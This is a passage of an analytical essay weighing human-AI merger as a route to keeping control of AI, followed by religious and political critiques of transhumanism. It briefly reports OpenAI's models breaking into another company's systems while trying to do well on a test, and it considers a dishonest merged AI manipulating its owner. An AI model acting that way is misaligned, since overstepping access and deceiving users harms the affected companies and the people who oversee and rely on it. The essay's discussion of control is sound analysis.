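Even if people could survive a merger, they would need a good reason to risk one. Sam Altman and Elon Musk have argued that joining with advanced AI is the best way to avoid losing control to it. This argument is seriously flawed because an AI connected to someone's brain is no easier to make trustworthy than one in a data centre. Engineers are also unlikely to build the necessary interface in time.

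### The case for joining the machines

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman called merging "probably our best-case scenario". He thinks superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He also thinks two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so he wants humans and AI to form a single team whose members care about one another. Otherwise, he expects humans to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

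In interviews that same year for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, Musk explained why he had founded Neuralink. He thought that the more separate AI was from people, the more likely it was to turn on them, so he wanted to give the brain an extra layer, made of AI, that would feel like part of the person. This layer would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which is involved in urges such as hunger and fear. If the link were too slow, the AI would carry on without its human. ITPro's *Elon Musk* reports him saying in Dubai that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem". People who didn't merge might end up like house cats, which he told Wait But Why would be a good outcome.

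Musk also made the political argument that if billions of people each had an AI extension, they could keep one another in check, and no dictator or single AI system could dominate. This is almost the opposite of Altman's hope for a single team, and it is more realistic, since belonging to one species has never stopped humans from fighting. But giving everyone a capable assistant on a phone could also spread the power of AI widely, without surgery, so only Musk's argument about separateness requires a merger.

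Kurzweil thinks there will be no separate machines for people to lose control to. He told WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that humans will become hybrids of human and machine, and that the non-biological part of our intelligence will come to predominate.

For a merger to keep humans in control, three things would have to be true:

1. The interface arrives before AI is too powerful to control.
2. The human part contributes something that the machine part lacks.
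3. The combined being keeps human aims.

### Would the interface arrive in time?

Musk estimated in 2017 that people without disabilities could use a brain interface in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in disabled people. In November 2026, Neuralink was only starting the trial that could let it sell its implant to people with ALS. Ramez Naam told Wait But Why that it might be fifty years before people began to get implants for reasons other than disability.

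Most forecasts of AGI are much earlier than that. The expert panel with the latest date expects AGI in about 2050. At the historical rate of progress, engineers won't be able to record from a million neurons at once until 2096. Of the AI dates covered earlier, only the survey date for automating every occupation, 2098, is later than 2096. Even on Kurzweil's more hopeful schedule, which PC Gamer summarizes, people would have to control human-level AI by some other means for up to sixteen years before the merger.

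AI may well speed up the work on interfaces, as defenders of merging can reply, but people would then be relying on an unmerged AI to design the device meant to protect them from unmerged AI. This would be reasonable only if the AI designing the interface were much weaker, or much easier to check, than the AI they feared.

A deliberate slowdown in AI would also give interface makers more time. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which favours a fusion of human and machine, argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. Its author expects people to accept the risks of AI instead. If they do, merger looks very likely to come too late to serve as a safety measure.

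### What would the human part contribute?

If a person adds nothing to what an AI can do alone, anyone in a hurry will be tempted to leave the person out. Nobody has yet tested whether a person connected to an AI by a brain implant adds anything, but many researchers have compared people, AI systems and human-AI pairs on the same tasks.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23.

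The average hides an important difference. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks, and two of them show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
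| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments. A review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the AI either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong. For every 100 reviews, people made about four more answers wrong than they corrected.

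Overruling an AI well gets harder as the AI improves. If an AI is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a person who wants to improve on its answers has to find cases where it is wrong more than half the time. Someone who can do that is very useful, but it takes considerable skill.

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older kinds of AI, and pairs did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions. That gave some hope for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, analyses 420 newer papers on generative AI. Pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included an AI working alone. AI agents did most of the analysis, and the researchers checked only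 small samples of their work.

Pairs did better in the new analysis when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. Practice might also help, and someone with a permanent implant would have years to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments have given people too little opportunity to learn how to work with an AI.

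Medicine provides evidence for both sides. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which a clinician and one language model made more accurate diagnoses together than either did alone. But in August 2026, four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors, adding a doctor to correct its mistakes will probably make care worse. They also worry that doctors who rely on AI will lose their skills, which would leave them with even less to contribute. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that one of the four runs an AI health company and another has invested in OpenAI.

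Musk could cite *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial in which the problem was communication. Language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people without them. A better interface might have helped a lot, because the models could identify the conditions but that information did not reach the users. It would help the people judging hotel reviews less, because they could already see the AI's answer and sometimes rejected it when it was right.

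### What happened to the chess teams

Chess has the longest history of human-computer teams. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed "Advanced Chess", in which people play with a computer's help, and he played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León in 1998, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). He hoped to show that a human guiding a computer was stronger than either alone.

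For a while he was right. Human-computer teams dominated a 2005 online chess tournament, and two amateurs using three computers won it by beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). The amateurs' success suggests that skill in using computers could matter more than skill at chess.

Engines then improved until the human had nothing to add. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human had usually chosen between programs when they gave conflicting advice. Choosing between engines has since become useful again because they now work in different ways, but a program makes the choice. According to Medical Economics, AI alone had overtaken the best teams by 2017, twenty years after Kasparov's defeat.

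Every chess player has the same simple goal, but in most of life people disagree about what to aim for. A person might therefore still contribute by choosing the goal long after the machine had become better at everything else. The case for merger depends heavily on whether the human part can keep choosing it.

### Whose aims would the combined mind have?

Nick Bostrom doubts that brain interfaces will produce superintelligence. A discussion in *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes his reasons from the 2014 book. The risks of surgery include cognitive decline, so healthy people would need a very large benefit to accept it. They could get most of the benefits, such as internet access, more safely by using their eyes and hands. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a visual cortex that is very good at interpreting them.

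His most important objection is that sending more information into the brain won't make anyone think much faster unless engineers also upgrade the parts that make sense of it, which make up almost the whole brain. An artificial replacement for all those parts would itself be an AGI, and it could work just as well outside a skull.

A commenter in the same discussion replied that engineers may learn to copy some parts of the brain before others, and that hybrids would be ahead in the meantime. That is plausible, but the commenter also expected hybrids to offload more and more thinking to the machine until the organic brain was a tiny fraction of the mind. Kurzweil expects much the same. In a mind expanded a millionfold, the biological part would do about a millionth of the computing.

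The human part of a merged mind can be in charge even if it is small. In Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a reply to Bostrom, machines do most of the intellectual work while brains remain the "values and goal center". Musk's comparison with the limbic system supports this, because the cortex does most of our clever thinking but spends much of its time getting us the food, safety and company that the limbic system makes us seek.

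The comparison offers limited reassurance. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in the same bodies, and neither could survive without the other, whereas an AI gets its aims from training and could run without the brain connected to it. People also often overrule their urges, for example when they diet, and a much more intelligent AI layer might overrule the person connected to it in the same way. Whether it did would depend on how well engineers had trained it to pursue that person's goals.

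Connecting an AI to a person's brain doesn't by itself make the AI serve that person's aims, which is the problem merger was supposed to solve. If engineers can build an AI that does this reliably, it can run in a data centre, and connecting an unreliable one to a brain would only give it better access to its owner. Replying to Altman, Hudson (2017) pointed out in *We're not in the merge* that the plan assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. A close link might help somewhat, since brain signals could give an AI more precise information about what its owner wants. But the AI might still not pursue those wants, and a dishonest one could use the same information to manipulate its owner.

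Outsiders could interfere too. Wait But Why warns that a hacker might use a brain interface to steal thoughts and memories, or to insert thoughts. A victim might change their vote without suspecting any tampering. Today's implants mostly read signals about movement, so a hacker might take over a cursor but couldn't plant a political opinion. But a merger needs devices that can write detailed information into the brain, and the more precisely they write, the more damage a hacker could do.

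Ordinary computer security gives little reason for confidence that people who merged with AI would stay in control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems while trying to do well on a test. The company that supplied the artificial part of someone's mind would also have legitimate access to it for updates and repairs. Newsday expects the race to enhance brains to come with a race to mine their data, and sees a particular risk if the company behind the implant sells advertising. A person whose mind depended on such a company would have little power to refuse its terms.

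### Are we merging already?

Altman answers the problem of timing by saying that the merge started years ago. In his 2017 post he counted phones, social media feeds and search engines as part of it, and wrote that people could merge by plugging in electrodes or by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

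This view has some merit, because people already rely on devices to remember, navigate and write, and a good tool can come to feel like part of its user. If that counts as merging, it doesn't require surgery, and better interfaces are just the next step. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, also uses the word for changes already under way, but argues that the end result would be humanity's replacement.

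The looser merger is not an encouraging plan for staying in control, though. As examples of merging, Altman wrote that "our phones control us", that feeds determine how people feel, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet until he made an effort to resist it. In each example, the human is losing control. A chatbot also remains separate from its user, however friendly they become, so this kind of merger lacks the feature that Musk thought would make AI safe.

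Musk's more modest defence is better. When Wait But Why asked whether a faster link would be enough, given how much faster computers think, he said it wouldn't solve every problem but was "directionally correct". An interface could help people supervise AI without making them its equal. Bostrom makes a similar case for enhancing human intelligence biologically in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He says it would not let people keep up with machines, and would bring superintelligence sooner because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thinks it would be better on balance to have more competent people in charge of the transition.

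Supervisors don't always need to be as capable as the system they supervise. A proof checker is a fairly simple program, but it can verify a formal proof that is too long for anyone to follow, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People can rely on such a proof without merging with an AI. Most decisions have no such checker, and it is much harder to verify that a business plan is honest or that a new drug is safe. But researchers can work on better ways to check AI now, whereas an interface that could make a person part of an AI may be decades away.

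## What do religious critics object to?

Some religious thinkers would object to merging with machines even if it were safe and kept humans in control. They think transhumanists are wrong about what a person is, what is bad about human life, and who could fix it. Their objections count mostly against uploading and Kurzweil's hopes for the merger, and have little bearing on whether superhuman AI will arrive. Other believers reject these objections.

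### The Vatican's position

Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. Its subject is safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The signing came 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the workers of the industrial revolution. Leo XIV had already linked his choice of name to AI, which he considers part of another industrial revolution.

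By then, Vatican bodies had published two documents that deal with transhumanism. Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, wrote *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which is mainly about how human intelligence differs from AI. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) responds to transhumanism itself at greater length and cites Kurzweil's 2024 book as an example. The commission's theologians advise the Vatican, so their work carries less authority than an encyclical, though Leo approved the document's publication.

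The International Theological Commission calls transhumanism naive and arrogant. It uses "posthumanism" to mean the view that there is no fixed human form worth preserving, and calls this view a form of escapism.

Neither document opposes technology itself. The two dicasteries consider technological progress part of God's plan for creation. The commission welcomes medical advances and thinks the desire to surpass oneself is part of being human. It defines enhancement as improving people's abilities beyond what is normal or average, and asks how far this may go rather than forbidding it. By that definition, an implant that lets a paralysed woman move a cursor is treatment, while a millionfold expansion of her mind is enhancement. The commission says any improvement must balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible", a test too vague to settle a case such as a memory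 implant for an old man whose memory is normal for his age.

### A person is not information

In AI research, a system counts as intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it produces them. *Antiqua et Nova* contrasts this with the Christian view, in which intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and relationships with others. Body and soul form a single nature rather than two things joined together. The commission therefore objects to treating self-awareness as data that someone could move to a more durable medium than flesh. On this view, an emulation of Ada would be only a very detailed record of her. Philosophers raise similar doubts using puzzles about copies, but the Catholic argument starts from the nature of the body.

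The commission also compares transhumanism with Gnosticism, a group of ancient beliefs in which salvation meant escape from the material world. The comparison fits uploading better than it fits Kurzweil's merger, which begins inside a living brain. Kurzweil expects people to still have bodies, which they could redesign at will. Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian, contrasts uploading with the Christian hope of resurrection, which includes the body and depends on God.

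None of this implies that superintelligence is impossible. The dicasteries allow that a future AGI might *appear* truly intelligent, and say only that its intelligence would still be functional. Good's intelligence explosion requires only functional intelligence. The dicasteries' claim that human thought is a creative process that "eludes programming" is weaker. If "creative" means producing new and valuable ideas, the mathematics of 2026 makes the claim hard to defend. If it means having an inner life, no achievement by a machine could count against the claim.

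Alan Turing answered a simpler religious objection in 1950, in the same paper that introduced his test. Some believers held that machines can't think because God gives souls only to humans. Turing replied that this objection limits God's power, since God could presumably give a soul even to an elephant. He compared people who build thinking machines to parents, who provide a home for a soul without creating it. This is a good reply to the claim that souls make thinking machines impossible, but it doesn't help Ada, who could not know whether God had given her emulation a soul, or whether that soul was hers.

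In the Talmud, the Jewish scholar Rava makes an artificial man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. A chatbot would pass Zeira's test easily, so speech no longer distinguishes people from artificial beings as it does in the story.

Buddhists deny that anyone has a permanent self or soul, a view that Parfit noted in *Reasons and Persons* was close to his own. A Buddhist can agree with Kurzweil that a person is a changing pattern, but still regard the wish to preserve that pattern for ever as the kind of craving that causes suffering. James Hughes, a sociologist and former Buddhist monk, supports enhancement and thinks technology might help people become wiser and more compassionate.

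### Mortality and dependence are not defects

The commission supports the struggle against unjust conditions, but it suspects that transhumanism begins instead with resentment of human life as it is. It argues that everyone is vulnerable and depends on others, and that disabled people show this most clearly. It says that disability can be part of who a person is and an occasion for "good, wisdom and beauty", without claiming that God directly wills a disability that someone is born with. It also fears that if people are acceptable only once they have improved themselves, those who haven't will come to seem superfluous, a concern that does not depend on any belief about God.

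The American bioethicist Leon Kass made the best-known case for mortality in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), an essay that draws on his Jewish background. Kass argued that people take life seriously because they know it is short. Homer's gods, who can't die, lead rather frivolous lives and can't show the courage of a soldier who risks death. He also thought people who long for immortality want something more years would not give them, such as wholeness or wisdom.

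Kass's argument is stronger against living forever than against living to 150, and it leaves unclear where between the two the harm would begin. He may be right that an endless life would lose its structure, but people now live much longer on average than in 1900 and don't seem noticeably less serious.

Transhumanists reply that such arguments treat death as good only because it has been unavoidable. In Nick Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon eats thousands of people every day, and wise men say this is natural and gives life meaning. When engineers kill it, people are horrified that the work didn't start sooner. The fable is persuasive about disease and the miseries of old age, but it assumes that killing the dragon does no hidden harm, which Kass disputes.

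Saint Paul calls death the last enemy, so Christians can't easily call it a benefit, and the commission doesn't praise it as Kass does. It objects instead to seeking immortality in this world and by technical means, when God offers eternal life beyond it. This objection makes good sense to someone who expects a resurrection, but it loses most of its force for someone who doesn't, because their only alternative to a longer life is no further life.

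The Qur'an says that every soul will taste death, and that Noah lived among his people for a thousand years less fifty. The scholar Aisha Musa took the latter phrase as the title of an essay on extreme longevity, in which she argued that very long life is not in itself contrary to the Qur'an. A Muslim who accepts her reading could welcome treatments for ageing but could not expect them to let anyone avoid death and judgement.

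### Salvation cannot be engineered

Some Christian critics also want humans to be transformed. Dante invented the word *trasumanar* for passing beyond the human in heaven, and Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, wrote that the Son of God became human to make us God. The commission cites both and says the dispute is about who does the transforming. In the Christian account, God offers the transformation as a gift and people accept it, which the commission calls "the exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification".

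*Theosis*, the union of humans with God, is especially important to Orthodox Christians. In *Godmanhood vs Mangodhood* (2019), the theologian Brandon Gallaher uses a contrast from Russian religious thought to distinguish Christ, who is God become human, from the transhumanist, who tries to become God without Christ.

The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters argues that transhumanists are naive about progress because they forget how readily people turn good things to bad uses. Non-believers can also assess this argument. A more intelligent person has more power but isn't necessarily kinder, so a merged mind could be a million times more capable and just as selfish. Some supporters of enhancement answer that drugs or implants might improve people's morals too. Peters could reply that the people deciding what counts as an improvement would have the same faults as everyone else, and that the companies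 selling it might too.

Religious critics also warn about idolatry. Mares (2026) reports the commission's warning that people who put total trust in technology may replace the living God with a "virtual God". Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reproduces the dicasteries' quotation from the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man who makes an idol is better than the thing he worships, because he has life and it never had any. A few people do treat AI as something to worship. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote a godhead based on AI. The commission is more concerned about people who turn to machines for the meaning of life, and it mentions requests for virtual blessings and exorcisms.

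In 2019 the Southern Baptists' ethics commission published a statement of principles on AI, signed by many American evangelicals. The signers expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but denied that it would ever have the same worth as a human being or satisfy people's longing for a perfect world. So they could accept much of Kurzweil's forecast about machines and still reject what he hopes people will gain from them.

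### Believers who want to go further

Religious supporters of transhumanism usually name Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, as their forerunner. He thought evolution moved towards greater complexity and consciousness. He believed human minds were already forming a layer of thought around the Earth, which he called the noosphere, and would eventually converge on an "Omega Point" that he identified with Christ. He saw the first electronic computers and thought they would help this process.

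Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's superiors stopped him from publishing his main works on the subject, and in 1962 the Vatican warned readers that they contained serious errors. Pope Francis later cited him with approval in an encyclical.

Teilhard's scheme resembles Kurzweil's six epochs, which also lead from matter through life and mind to an intelligent cosmos. But Teilhard believed that Omega already exists and draws the universe towards itself, and that people reach it through love. In Kurzweil's version, intelligence spreads because engineers build more of it, so the price of computing is evidence about his version but not Teilhard's.

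Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, believed humanity had a duty to use science to bring all its dead ancestors back to life.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which began in Utah in 2006 and is independent of the Mormon church, answers the charge of self-deification. Mormons have traditionally taught that God was once as humans are now, and that humans may become as God is. Members of the association believe God intends people to use science and technology as one means of becoming like God and of achieving resurrection. If they are right, engineers take part in salvation instead of replacing God. But the argument requires God to be the same kind of being as humans, which most other Christians reject.

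The Christian Transhumanist Association's argument relies on less unusual beliefs. Its members hold that God's mission is to renew creation, and that Christ calls people to work against illness, hunger, injustice and death. This is the strongest religious case for enhancement, because Christians have run hospitals for centuries without thinking they were usurping God. If curing blindness is cooperation with God, slowing ageing might be too. The Catholic commission could answer that restoring a human life, as doctors do, is different from redesigning it, as transhumanists want to do. That distinction is hard to apply to ageing, which is normal but also kills people.

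### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, directs religious suspicion at those who want to stop technology. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes them as warnings about government overreach and a one-world state. According to Fortune (2026), he repeated the series near the Vatican in March 2026, where institutions objected, and he has co-written two essays on the theme for *First Things*.

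In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution, Thiel pointed out a "plot hole" in Vladimir Solovyov's and Robert Hugh Benson's tales of the Antichrist, according to The Singju Post's transcript. The Antichrist takes over the world, but it is hard to see why everyone lets him. Thiel's explanation is that people would be afraid. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes him as saying that people's default answer to existential risks is one-world governance, so the Antichrist would win power by talking about Armageddon "nonstop".

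Peter Thiel's descriptions of the Antichrist make critics of AI look sinister. Canterel's *Fear and Loathing in San Francisco* quotes his definition of the Antichrist as "a luddite who wants to stop all science". The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) reports that he called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

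Part of the argument doesn't depend on theology. Stopping AI research everywhere would require enormous power over everyone, and whoever held that power might abuse it. Thiel's interviewer read out a passage in which Bostrom calls for "effective global governance" to deal with dangerous technologies. A person who fears tyranny can reasonably ask who would oversee the people in charge.

Arc answers that Thiel's Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel. Before the lectures, Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) said it was unclear whether they would express real concern or deflect criticism of his companies. A world state would have uses for the surveillance software that Palantir sells. These are reasons to be suspicious of Thiel, but they don't show that he is wrong.

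A better answer is that a tyrant can exploit a fear whether or not it is justified, so the fact that warnings about AI might help a tyrant is not evidence that AI is safe. A tyrant could equally promise abundance and eternal youth. Also, not every limit leads to a world state. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but they remained separate governments and the Cold War continued.

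Thiel's theology is also open to challenge. The Catholic Catechism describes the deception of the Antichrist as one in which man glorifies himself in place of God, and says it begins whenever people claim to fulfil within history a hope that only God can fulfil beyond it. A world government that promised perfect peace would fit this description, but so would a company that promised to abolish death, which makes the description a better fit for Kurzweil than for Thunberg.

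### Is the Singularity itself a religion?

Secular critics have also called the whole idea of the Singularity a false religion. The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced Western enthusiasm for machines back to medieval monks who hoped the useful arts would restore the perfection Adam lost. He saw the search for AI as a late example. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writers. Both groups feel out of place in the present world and expect a new one in which people have better bodies. Geraci added that such promises help researchers win money and prestige.

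The philosopher John Gray was harsher in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), grouping Kurzweil with Victorians who used séances to look for scientific proof of an afterlife and with Bolsheviks who hoped science would conquer death. In his view, they all wanted science to rescue them from what it had shown about human beings.

The parallel is close for Kurzweil and looser for others.

| End-times belief | Counterpart in Singularity forecasts | Where the likeness fails |
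|---|---|---|
| History is heading for a complete break | Vinge's horizon, Kurzweil's 2045 | Forecasters can check some of the trends they rely on |
| The faithful receive new bodies | Merger and uploading | Good's intelligence explosion involves only machines |
| God defeats death | Kurzweil's backups and nanobots | Engineers would have to do the work, and could fail |
| God judges the good and the wicked | None | A superintelligence might kill or benefit everyone alike |
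| Nobody can prevent the end | Kurzweil's claim that progress is inevitable | Governments and companies can stop building AI |

Kurzweil replies that his belief in the Singularity rests on understanding, not faith. That reply is fair for the parts of his forecast that rest on data, but less convincing for the 2045 date. When Christ did not return on 22 October 1844, as William Miller's followers had expected, some of them kept the date and decided that the promised event had taken place in heaven. Kurzweil has likewise kept his date but changed what he predicts will happen then. Other forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, instead move their dates when new measurements arrive.

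The parallel can also explain the forecast's appeal. Someone who longs to escape death may accept weak evidence that escape is near, so believers' enthusiasm should carry little weight. If hope shapes the forecasts, forecasters should tend to place the Singularity just within their own lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala looked for that pattern in their collection of AI predictions and did not find it.

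Even if the parallel fits well, it can't show that the forecast is false. People can believe a true thing for bad reasons, and whether automated research would speed up depends on quantities such as r, not on what anyone hopes. In 1946, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb published *One World or None*, a choice that Thiel compares with "Antichrist or Armageddon". They used apocalyptic language about weapons that were real, but they have so far been wrong that only a united world could survive them.

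## What do political critics object to?

Politicians and writers on the American left and right object to the Singularity for similar reasons. They say that a few rich people are choosing humanity's future without asking anyone else, that enhancement would divide citizens into classes, and that "merger" is a polite name for replacing the species. The first objection is the strongest because it doesn't depend on whether the Singularity happens. By early December 2026, the critics had changed public debate much more than the law.

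### Who gets to decide?

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made a conservative case against transhumanism in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference on 4 September 2025. He said the American republic depends on the worth and liberty of the common man. He thinks transhumanists want to overcome common limits and common lives, so their future has no place for farmers or construction workers, who make their living through physical work. He described twenty years of smartphones, social media and data collection as a transfer of power "from us to them" that nobody consented to, and he expects AI to continue it.

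Joe Allen, an editor for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. The Blaze's *The cyborg future is coming* quotes his definition of transhumanism, which many transhumanists would accept. Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Allen warns that AIs able to improve their own code could multiply and mutate like bacteria.

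Steve Bannon, a strategist in Donald Trump's first White House, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, both attacked "oligarchs" at a Washington conference on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. Sanders said the American people must make the decisions about AI, and Bannon said nobody could trust the industry's executives. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, similarly complains that AI companies deploy extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

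Developing an invention without a public vote is harder to defend when the invention is advanced AI. The usual defence is that customers can decline to buy it, but some of the people building advanced AI say it could kill people who never bought it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a post in which Sanders wrote that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, society would be irresponsible to let them go further.

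Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, gives the opposite answer in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He thinks markets spread the gains from technology widely, and that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder. If AI cured diseases, delaying it would lead to deaths. But by the same reasoning, people who rush AI would be responsible for any deaths that haste caused, so settling the argument requires estimating the deaths from both delay and haste.

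Andreessen also distrusts company heads who ask for regulation. Fisher and Severini quote his charge that some of them want a government-approved cartel, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Bannon is just as suspicious of these executives' new caution. Critics of concentrated power face a difficulty here, because an agency that approves every advanced model might protect the few companies that can afford the approval process.

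Both senators warn about jobs too. Sanders's *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* cites his own report's estimate that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. Hawley expects self-driving vehicles to put millions of drivers out of work almost at once. Company surveys don't yet show job losses on this scale. Even so, workers have less bargaining power once a machine could replace them, even if no one has bought it yet.

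The right is divided over AI and transhumanism. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* notes that on the day of Hawley's speech, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Trump at an event down the street. The American Conservative called it silly to treat transhumanism, a fringe notion, as conservatism's main enemy. Few voters call themselves transhumanists, but the idea has wealthy backers. Musk and Altman have both founded companies to connect brains to computers.

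### Would enhancement divide citizens?

In a 2004 article for *Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas. "The first victim of transhumanism might be equality," he wrote. People differ in beauty, strength and intelligence, but democracies give them equal rights in the belief that they share a human essence that matters more. Fukuyama asked what rights some people would claim over those left behind if they turned themselves into something superior. He also doubted that anyone could improve one trait without disturbing others; people who never felt jealousy, for example, might never feel love.

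Hawley thinks the inequality is intended. He quotes Julian Huxley, the biologist and eugenicist who popularized the word "transhumanism", as saying in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley takes the few to be a ruling elite and predicts a caste system in which genetically modified people rule the rest. The essay hardly supports that reading, since Huxley goes on to say that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Huxley's support for eugenics is still a fair reason to ask who would choose the improvements.

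Nick Bostrom replied to Fukuyama that the circle of people with full rights has grown over time to include men without property, women and people of every race. He thinks it could grow again to include the enhanced. This answers only half of Fukuyama's question, because ordinary people could agree to treat enhanced people as equals but might have no way to make the enhanced do the same for them.

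The sociologist James Hughes, who supports enhancement, proposed a political remedy in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Under his "democratic transhumanism", governments would test enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone, and persons would have rights whether or not they were still human in the ordinary sense. Kurzweil relies more on the market. He argues that only the rich can afford new technologies while they work badly, but that they become cheap by the time they work well, as mobile phones did.

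Kurzweil's argument addresses access better than equality. By his recent figures, the computing for a millionfold expansion of one mind would cost roughly $200,000 to $800,000 in 2045. If prices kept halving every sixteen months, it would cost about a hundredth of that nine years later, which many people could afford. But anyone who still spent the original sum would then get a hundred times as much computing. Falling prices let everyone buy more, but they don't change the ratio between what rich and poor people can buy. The price of brain surgery may also fall much more slowly than the price of computing. If a hundred times more computing made little difference to how well someone thought, both the inequality and the benefit of merging would be small.

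Equal access would still leave people under pressure to get implants. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) quotes D. Scott Phoenix, who told a TED audience that they would one day accept a brain chip: "Someone you work with will get it first." He expects people to hold out for a while and then give in, because the advantages will be hard to compete with. If he is right, workers would have little freedom to refuse implants even if a government offered them free to everyone.

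### Is merger a polite name for replacement?

In *The Nation* in July 2026, Torres distinguished technologies that improve human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those that would turn people into something else. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age, and could share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between individuals blurred. Torres concluded that they would be a new species, "digital posthumans", and that such a merger would replace humanity. Torres also argued that billionaires would keep the merger for themselves, and that everyone else would become obsolete and then disposable.

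The first part of this argument is plausible for uploading, which Altman once called the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love. It doesn't apply to a paralysed man who moves a cursor with an implant. The claim about billionaires is a guess about motives, and AI companies have so far sold their products as widely as they could. Torres's own figure for ChatGPT is 900 million users a week. Torres writes that the enslavement and elimination of ordinary people is Altman's "best-case scenario", but Altman used that phrase for a successful merger. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

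Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the beliefs they blame TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and Longtermism. The first four are older movements that hope to transform humanity or spread intelligence through space. The other three are communities concerned with clear reasoning, doing the most good, and the far future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, funding and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that they drive the race to AGI. They recommended that engineers build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

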